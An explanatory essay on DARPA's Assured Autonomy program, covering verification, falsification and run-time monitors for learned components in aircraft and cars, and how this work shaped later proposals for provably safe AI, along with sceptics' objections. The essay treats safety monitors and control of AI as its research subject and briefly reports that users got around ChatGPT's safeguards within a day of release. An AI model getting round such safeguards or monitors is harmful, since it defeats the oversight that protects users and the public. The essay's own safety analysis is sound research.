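# DARPA's Assured Autonomy Program and Its Influence on Proposals for Provably Safe AI

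## What the Assured Autonomy program set out to do and what it showed

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US Department of Defense that funds early-stage technology. DARPA announced the program in August 2017 to find ways of assuring the safety of vehicles and other machines that contain machine-learned parts. The program studied cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, and focused on those with learning-enabled components. These are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than set by rules an engineer wrote. From 2023, several groups of researchers proposed that powerful general-purpose AI should also have mathematical safety guarantees. The program's influence on those proposals depends first on what its researchers achieved with aircraft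 and cars.

### Why a neural network could not pass the older tests

In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective contractors, the program's first manager, Sandeep Neema (2017), compared two electronic brakes. A driver operates the first, and engineers can assure its safety. The second works by itself to avoid collisions, so it needs a camera, a neural network to interpret the images and perhaps a controller that learns how the car handles. Engineers had no accepted way to assure the safety of such a system.

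Developers usually followed a strict design standard and then tested the finished product for compliance. When it announced the program, DARPA (2017) explained that those standards mostly assumed a human operator, and that they assumed a system stops learning once it enters service. In aviation, developers must also trace each piece of software back to a requirement and show that their tests exercise its whole structure. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, pointed out that neither check is meaningful for a neural network. No single weight represents a design choice traceable to a requirement, and tests can easily cover the whole structure without exposing any unintended behaviour.

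Driving vehicles until their accident statistics showed they were safe was also impractical. Neema cited a RAND estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA held that it gave very little confidence about rare, disastrous events.

### Continual assurance and the program's course

DARPA responded by treating assurance as work that continues after delivery. The program's official page, *Assured Autonomy*, defines "continual assurance" as assurance of safety and correct function that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate in operation as the system and its environment change. The assurance is provisional because a proof or test done at design time holds only under certain assumptions, such as that the camera's images roughly resemble those used in training. Neema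 called the result "conditional evidence", and something on board has to check that the conditions still hold.

He also gave bidders a table of targets, marked as illustrative, for how much DARPA wanted the scale to grow. "Dimensions" here are the variables that describe the system's state.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system under verification | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 | 100 dimensions, 4–6 |
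| Computing overhead of monitoring | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in an assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth of that | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The first phase had ended by January 2020, when DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described the teams' work on three kinds of vehicle. Boeing provided a taxiing aircraft, to which UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. applied assurance tools. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle centre on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, where a verified learned component separated ground from obstacles in laser scans. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seafloor structures without a prior map. Neema saw significant progress but said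 that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

The program was planned to run in three phases over 48 months, ending in spring 2022, but at least part of it lasted into the second half of 2024. In May 2022, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still described the program in the present tense and named William Martin as project lead. DARPA's page gives no closing date, so the best evidence is a procurement record for one contract, HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, which shows Vanderbilt's award growing from $7.2 million to $9.9 million and its end date moving from April 2022 to 30 August 2024.

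### The methods

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers had already done this for conventional software, including in HACMS, DARPA's earlier program on hack-resistant code. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, applies formal verification to two neural networks that Boeing had developed for Assured Autonomy. Their tool, Venus, takes a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and determines whether the network's output lies in Y for every input in X. It rewrites the problem as a system of linear constraints and searches for an input that violates the requirement. If no such input exists, the requirement holds for all of X, even when X contains infinitely many inputs.

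One of the networks had about 100,000 neurons and sorted camera images into vehicles, people and unfamiliar objects. The team checked whether its classification of an image could change if no pixel value moved by more than a small amount ε. For ε = 0.0001, Venus proved the classification stable on all 20 test images, taking about 40 minutes for each. For ε = 0.001, it proved 6 stable, found counterexamples for 2 and reached its two-hour limit on the other 12. For ε = 0.01, it proved none stable and found 10 counterexamples. The other network, which decided when to abandon a landing, had two layers of 128 neurons, and Venus resolved every query about it in under a second. Network size is therefore a severe limit on verification. The choice of requirement is also a limit, because proving that a classification is stable does not show that it is correct, and the image classifier had an overall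 error rate of about 30%.

Falsification, unlike proof, tries to show that a system can break its requirement. An automated search, usually in simulation, looks for conditions under which this happens, and can use the result of each run to choose the next. Falsification suits systems that are too large, or interact too closely with their surroundings, for a proof. Even a long search that finds no failure may have missed one.

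Run-time assurance is meant to keep a system safe even if its learned component fails. A monitor watches the system in operation and switches to a simpler, trusted backup when the system breaks an assumption or a limit. The monitors in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) check the component's outputs against set bounds, or check the state of the aircraft directly, such as its position on the runway. In DARPA's first-phase exercise, Boeing's test aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it, and it stopped when noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera image. This approach works without anyone understanding the neural network, but it requires a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, which the Collins engineers listed as a potential problem. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight cannot. For collision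 avoidance in flight, Cofer described a demonstration with a second, conventional planner and a selector that compared where each planner's route would lead. Engineers still use the same arrangement, called the "Simplex architecture". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes it the run-time layer of a design for much newer AI components.

The results of this work go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A main claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on tests, proofs and monitoring data. DARPA wanted assurance cases that software could re-evaluate during operation. If a monitor detects that the camera images no longer resemble the training images, evidence that depends on that resemblance becomes weaker, and so do the claims that rest on it. According to the program's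 Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Collins, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked on machine-checkable cases of this kind. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) extends the idea to cover updates after deployment, but works out only the design-time stage.

### TaxiNet: searching for failures

TaxiNet was Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along a runway. A neural network used images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A hand-written controller used these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched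 for conditions that would make the system fail. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used in training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

They described the surroundings in a short program in Scenic, a language for writing scenes as probability distributions. The program drew the time of day evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, left out rain two times in three and chose among six types of cloud. It placed the plane up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. The flight simulator X-Plane then rendered the camera images and computed the plane's motion for 30 seconds. VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit that managed the search, checked each run against a formula in metric temporal logic, a notation for what must hold and by when:

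◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the cross-track error, the distance from the centreline in metres. The square means "always from then on" and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". The plane had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then had to stay there. It needed this time because many runs began outside the limit. VerifAI also scored each run by how close the plane had come to the boundary between success and failure, with positive scores for success and negative scores for failure.

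In a little over 4,000 random runs, the original network met the requirement 55% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the plane left the runway. Early-morning runs failed consistently, which the researchers attributed to dim light. The plane also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. The afternoon failures were harder to explain because the image was bright. Performance varied from hour to hour under a clear sky, but much less under cloud. The researchers noticed that the plane's shadow enters the image shortly after noon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. Every failing case passed when they gave the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimates, so the network alone was at fault.

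They then retrained it, each time with as many images as the original had used:

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | The same range of scenes, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | More scenes near the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

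Since the number of images stayed the same, the improvement came from variety. The trouble with clouds and time of day went away, but the intersection remained a problem. Even the specialised version typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions over the rest of the runway. In another experiment, reported in the appendix to the full version, Fremont and colleagues trained the generic network further with 20% more images. Extra images of ordinary scenes raised its success rate from 82% to 85%. Contrary to expectation, images drawn from the conditions in which it tended to fail left the rate at 82%, and images of the intersection lowered it to 73%.

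Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program as much as on the network, because they were measured over one particular mixture of times of day, weather and awkward starting positions. They should not be read as a forecast for a real airport.

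### The racing car: proving a property of a model

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) attempted a proof about a small racing car that steers itself through hallways using lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser. A neural network turned the lidar readings directly into a steering angle. To keep the problem manageable, the team fixed the throttle, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and made every corner a 90-degree right turn. The paper acknowledges a DARPA and Air Force contract without naming Assured Autonomy, but the program's tools portal lists it among its publications, and the University of Pennsylvania, where the researchers worked, was one of the program's teams.

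The proof required equations for everything that happens between one steering command and the next lidar reading. One set described the car's motion in terms of its position, speed and heading, and the other used geometry to calculate the length of each laser ray. If the wall ahead is at distance d, the car's heading is θ and a ray leaves at angle α from the car's nose, the reading is d / cos(θ + α). The calculation is hard partly because the cosine is close to zero when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, so a slight uncertainty about the heading becomes a very large one about the reading.

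The requirement was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway would not come within 0.3 m of a wall for seven seconds, long enough to round one corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. A tool called Verisig rewrote the neural network in the same mathematical form as the model of the car. A second tool, Flow*, then computed a region large enough to contain every state the car and network could reach together. If no state in that region puts the car within 0.3 m of a wall, the requirement holds.

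Verisig verified 10 of 12 neural networks that used 21 lidar rays. To do so, it had to divide the car's range of starting positions into slices of half a centimetre or less, and each slice took between one and six and a half hours on average to verify. A network with 41 rays passed on 98 of its 100 slices. The tool did not finish with 61 rays, and a full lidar scan has 1,081. About a tenth of the computing time went to the neural network, and the rest went to modelling the car and the walls.

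Then the team drove the real car in a hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with each of the 12 networks in each of two conditions. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, but in only 72 of 120 with them uncovered. A shiny surface can deflect a laser ray so that the reading looks like open space, and the equations did not model such rays. One verified network hit a wall in all ten of its uncovered runs, while one of the two that Verisig had failed to verify avoided the walls in eight of ten. These crashes did not refute the proofs, because the proofs assumed a hallway without reflections. The team reproduced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but could not train a network to handle the missing rays.

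Later work has overcome some of the limits of 2020. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car would avoid collisions on a trip of any length, whereas the racing-car proof covered only seven seconds. Their proof applies to a formal model of a single highway lane with cars ahead or behind. They also found that the simulator for the exercise did not match its written specification, a difficulty similar to the one with the racing car.

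Fremont and colleagues identified conditions under which TaxiNet failed and showed that retraining eliminated some of those failures. They could not rule out failures from causes missing from the Scenic program, such as an unusual marking on the runway. Ivanov and colleagues proved that ten of their networks would never violate the one requirement they checked, even in ways nobody had imagined, but the proofs hold only in a hallway where every laser beam returns to the sensor.

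## How the program's work enters the proposals of 2023 and 2024

A later proposal could show the influence of Assured Autonomy in three ways. It might name the program, cite research that the program funded, or have an author who did some of that research. Similar ideas alone are not enough, because formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves things about them, is decades older than the program, and any work that draws on it will somewhat resemble Assured Autonomy.

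Two papers contain the main proposals of these years. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies done at least partly for the program. Sanjit Seshia of UC Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote two of those studies. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) has neither link to the program. Neither paper names DARPA or the program.

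### Tegmark and Omohundro: proof-carrying code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They assumed that some of it would be malicious or serve malicious people. AI companies mostly adjust a neural network until its behaviour suits human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro thought this inadequate against an adversary who searches for the remaining faults. They wanted mathematical proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

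They use "provably compliant system" as a general term for any combination of hardware, software and social arrangements that provably meets a formal specification. For software they adopted proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula had proposed in a 1998 thesis and in which each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and run only programs that had one. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design, make and spread a virus. Every stage of the plan fails because the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones all need a proof of safety before they will operate.

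Producing verified code takes four steps: finding an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. People had already done this for a few programs, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that people write the specification with AI's help and that AI do the other three steps.

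The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, there are 2²ⁿ of twice that length, but a prover that can split the task into two halves needs to search only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about 2 million candidates rather than 1.1 trillion. Checking a finished proof takes time proportional to its length, and the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof, and they would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. In 2023 no AI could verify code fully automatically, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged, but they expected one soon, and AI provers have improved greatly since.

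Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that provable safety is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they reasoned that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

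Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for neural networks is nearly the opposite of the program's. They expected, "controversially", that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seemed too messy to verify. In their view, networks have an advantage in learning because their output changes smoothly with their weights, so training can improve them in small steps. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code could run that algorithm just as efficiently. An AI might write the code directly, or researchers might extract the algorithm through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. For TaxiNet, this would mean replacing the network that reads the runway images with verified code. The Assured Autonomy teams kept their networks and added tests, proofs, monitors and backups. They also guarded mainly against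 accidental problems such as dim light or an obstructed camera, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that would hold against a superintelligent attacker.

The program's results give their view some support. Kouvaros and colleagues could prove little about a network of 100,000 neurons once they allowed more than very small changes to an image. But the neural network accounted for little of the computing time in the racing-car proofs, so replacing it with ordinary code would still leave most of the computation.

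Tegmark and Omohundro did not mention this evidence or cite any of the program's studies. They traced their approach to a 2013 paper and a 2023 talk by Omohundro and a 2018 talk by Tegmark. Tegmark did know of other DARPA work on formal verification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Russell and Dewey in 2015, gives the agency's HACMS program and seL4 as examples of recent progress. But they wrote it two years before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. If anything, the program's researchers drew on that article, since the TaxiNet study's opening sentence cites it on the need for rigorous ways to design systems that use machine learning.

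### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They grouped several existing lines of research, including Tegmark and Omohundro's, under the name "guaranteed safe AI" and described their common features. They argued that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

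A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee. Ideally the guarantee is a proof certificate, a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that limit that converges as computing time increases. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should be conservative where possible.

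An appendix puts this into symbols. The AI follows a policy π, which takes everything it has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The other parts are functions:

World model m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Safety specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

Verifier V: Π × M → P([0, 1])

Here S, A and O are the sets of possible world states, actions and observations, and Π and M are the sets of possible policies and world models. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the world's next state. The set allows for "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can say how likely the possibilities are. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, which could be the probability that no accident happens.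 The verifier computes or estimates that score and may return a range. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for policy π and world model m falls within a permitted set. Dalrymple and colleagues thought society should ideally decide how much risk to permit.

Any such guarantee is relative to the world model, and errors in the model can quickly weaken it. According to a formula in the paper, if a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The racing car took ten lidar readings a second for seven seconds, or 70 steps. If its model had a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a perfect proof would guarantee only a 49% probability of safety. With a 0.01% chance, the figure would be 99.3%.

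Dalrymple and colleagues also ranked the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models run from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. In between are a trained black-box simulator (level 1), causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) and models that someone has formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics (level 4). Specifications run from 0 to 7. Level 3 is a hand-written rule about a limited property, and level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context. The scale for verifiers is the most detailed:

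| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests |
| 3 | Fills in a test template at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Chooses new tests automatically in light of the system's responses |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose tests |
| 6 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
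| 7 | Combines this eventual coverage with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Also shows how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can set at zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof because, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued, a short program can check a proof that no person could follow.

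### The studies they cite and the people they share

Dalrymple and colleagues cited the program's work when discussing how to obtain a world model. They observed that engineers can sometimes write one by hand if they know or control the environment in which the system will operate, and they cited four works on aircraft and self-driving cars. One is a French report on autopilots. The other three are the TaxiNet study by Fremont and colleagues, the racing-car study and a set of track tests, and all three have ties to Assured Autonomy. The program helped to fund the TaxiNet study, and its tools portal includes the racing-car paper.

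The program also helped fund the track tests. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested how well a simulator predicts the behaviour of a real self-driving car. They made a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California. In the simulator, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. A program written in Scenic, the language used to describe TaxiNet's runway, varied when the pedestrian set out, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The team then repeated selected cases on the track with the real car and a dummy. Of the cases safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. Of those unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision.

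Such a comparison directly tests a world model, and it suggests that Dalrymple and colleagues rated these models too highly. They wrote that the manual approach would produce a world model at level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems closer, because none of the three studies formally verified its model against the laws of physics, as level 4 requires, and the racing-car model left out reflective surfaces.

These citations are also brief, sharing a single sentence that uses the studies as examples without discussing their results. Scenic has a larger role in a worked example about a self-driving car. The world model in that example is a set of driving scenarios, with models of the road, the weather, the other road users and the rest of the car. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended Scenic as one way to write these scenarios. The specification is a "rulebook", in which some rules take priority over others.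 While the car is driving, monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and a backup takes over if they do not. The backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules, but under weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

Scenic is older than the TaxiNet study, but Fremont and colleagues improved it in that study. Previously, a Scenic program fixed in advance how likely each scene was. They added parameters that a search algorithm can set, so the results of earlier tests can shape later ones. Assured Autonomy helped pay for the development of a tool that the 2024 paper recommends.

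The monitors and the backup closely resemble the program's run-time assurance, but both have an older source. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first published their principles in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), 13 months before DARPA announced the program. They proposed that designers identify the assumptions a system's safety depends on and have the system monitor them in operation. Where safety can't be proved at design time, as with self-driving cars, they suggested a simple verified backup and gave the Simplex architecture as an example. They also advised writing requirements for the whole system instead of its learned parts. Correct recognition of a pedestrian is hard to define, but a requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object is straightforward. TaxiNet's requirement follows this advice, since it limits the plane's distance from the centreline and does not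 mention the neural network.

The three components also predate the 2024 framework. Seshia and colleagues wrote that formal verification usually takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the property holds. The 2024 framework has the same parts under other names. Dalrymple and colleagues said the arrangement was not new and suggested that a problem-solving program from 1961 may have been the first to use it. They acknowledged a debt to Seshia's principles, listed a 2022 version among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI, and summarised its advice on verification, including the advice to connect proofs made at design time with assurance in operation. DARPA is only remotely connected with the 2016 version, as a co-sponsor of a semiconductor research program that funded one of the centres supporting the work.

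The strongest link between Assured Autonomy and the 2024 paper is therefore Seshia. He formulated his principles before the program began, and he and his colleagues then tried them out on an aircraft and a car with its support. He later became one of six "core authors" of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, below the two lead authors, David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse. The paper does not record who wrote which part, so it is only a guess that the self-driving example came from him.

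The acknowledgements explain the paper's origin differently. In them, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple, but not Seshia, thanked the hosts of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The four had recognised there how similar their research agendas were, and they called this "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation. Dalrymple also credited Eric Drexler, who had earlier described safe AI as a set of separate parts for specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution.

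### TaxiNet in the framework's terms

Dalrymple and colleagues did not place the program's studies on their scale for verifiers. The levels below are an interpretation of their descriptions.

| | TaxiNet | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Neural network that reads images, with a hand-written controller | Neural network that steers from lidar readings |
| World model | Scenic program and the X-Plane flight simulator | Equations for the car's motion and the lidar readings |
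| Safety specification | Come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there | Stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds |
| Verifier | VerifAI, which samples and searches | Verisig and Flow*, which construct a proof |
| Level of verifier | 3 or 4 | 9 |

VerifAI's simplest method was to draw scenes at random from the Scenic program, the random template of level 3. It could also learn from its results, as at level 4. In one experiment, after about 1,200 runs on a retrained network, the search put 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, the area around the intersection where the network did worst. Level 5 would require VerifAI to look inside the network, which Fremont and colleagues left for future work.

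In the notation of the formal definition, ψ(π, m) would be the probability that the plane meets its requirement in a scene from the Scenic program. VerifAI's estimate of 55% for the original network came from about 4,000 random runs, so its sampling error is roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. Sampling can therefore measure common failures quite precisely, but it is much less informative about rare ones. If the plane had succeeded in all 4,000 runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly have been one in 1,300. TaxiNet thus has every component the framework requires, but it lacks a strong guarantee.

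The racing car's verifier is far stronger because its proofs cover every starting position in the range, including untested ones. Verified networks still crashed among reflective surfaces. A strong verifier does not make up for a gap in the world model, so the framework grades the two separately. However, a proof can allow for some uncertainty. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues holds even if the car's reaction time and braking force vary during the trip, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues meant by a world model that returns a set of possibilities.

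### From runways to general AI

Dalrymple and colleagues applied the framework beyond vehicles, to examples such as household robots, medical diagnosis, screening orders for synthetic DNA and an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. They accepted that nobody could write adequate world models by hand for systems that deal with human users, the world economy or fragile ecosystems. AI would have to help, either by writing the models as readable programs or by learning from data how probable each of many theories is. Human behaviour may be impossible to predict accurately with a model that people can understand, so they suggested listing the ways a person might act and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

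The proposals include an argument that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, the argument goes, then such a model can exist.

Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they expected AI to do most of the work of finding proofs. They suggested training a prover that works only with mathematics and computer science and never acts on the outside world. But they allowed the AI under test to remain a neural network that nobody understands, rather than requiring ordinary code, because the verifier can check its outputs. In this respect their framework is closer to Assured Autonomy than to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which they included as one option.

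The specification changes most in the move to general AI. TaxiNet's requirement was a distance in metres, whereas a general assistant might need a requirement that rules out harm. In another appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues offered a starting point, in which every possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome. Someone would still have to choose the utilities and the default for each situation, and the world model would have to predict what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that doing this in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

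## Sceptics' replies on extending these methods to general AI

Sceptics doubt that anyone will meet that challenge. They also object that a proof covers only a model of the world, that nobody understands learned components well enough, and that proofs require too many resources. The two most direct critics do not discuss Assured Autonomy, although the racing car's crashes would have supported their case. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, draws on his experience maintaining Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is closer to the program's subject. It cites Seshia's principles and treats self-driving cars as a good test of what proofs can achieve, because the cars rely on machine learning and put lives at risk.

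### A proof covers only a model

Self-driving cars do not come with a proof that they will not crash, and Dickson does not expect them to, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers can at best prove something about a rough approximation of a physical system. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used the PropCheck tool to prove that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what a defective transistor might do. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

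Safety proofs are harder still in biology, where Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to require them. Dickson argued that predicting the effect of an unfamiliar virus would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. Google researchers collected 1.4 petabytes when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about DNA would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

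Some of the people most worried about AI agree. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their best reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A company that relies on tests, for example, assumes that conditions after release will resemble the tests. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, but it does not show that people can write an adequate model. Their other argument, that an AI that can carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, is weaker. A dangerous AI needs only one plan that works,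 whereas a verifier has to bound the consequences of every action it approves. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model represent its own uncertainty, so that greater uncertainty weakens the guarantee. Their bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step and n is the number of steps, and it becomes very weak over long periods. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 0.999 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for a million, which a controller acting ten times a second takes in 28 hours. For the same controller, keeping the bound at 0.99 for a year would require an ε of about one in 30 billion.

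The true probability of safety may be higher, because many model errors do no harm. Run-time assurance can also improve the bound. If a monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 model errors in time for a safe backup to take over, the bound for a million steps would return to 0.999. But that requires a safe backup, and an AI that runs a power grid cannot simply switch the grid off. The formula also requires a value for ε, which no proof can supply. An error rate measured while the shiny surfaces in the racing car's hallway were covered would have been far too low once the team uncovered them.

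In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued in reply to Dickson that physicists already have complete equations for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on those equations. Another commenter answered that nobody could work out from quantum field theory how water freezes under pressure without having observed real water. Engineers mostly use measurements made at the scale they work on and build in large margins for what their models leave out.

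Omohundro made a stronger argument elsewhere: a proof needs only a range that is certain to contain what will happen, not an exact prediction. This works well for a car's braking force, as the highway proof by Prebet and colleagues showed. For human behaviour, the range may have to be so wide that almost no system could be proved safe. If the range includes everything a user might do with a piece of advice, no advice is provably safe. Dickson's objection therefore holds for people and much of biology, but it is weaker for machines whose makers choose the parts and control the surroundings.

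One bet tests, on a small scale, how far physical proofs can go. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 projects, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from Goldhaber, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that nobody would verify such a design and make at least three copies by the end of 2026. Goldhaber later put the probability of success below 10%, because he had expected a relevant project to start within six months and none had. This shows a lack of effort more than impossibility, but a lock is far simpler than a cell.

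### Harm has no formula

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested that its supporters try to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory. These would have to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his research on gene drives and biosecurity. Boeing, by contrast, could state TaxiNet's requirement in metres. Hatfield-Dodds regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology.

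Dickson raised a similar problem with misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, and the developer of a chatbot cannot know whether a user will put its answer in a private email or a political speech. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that a robust definition of "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts.

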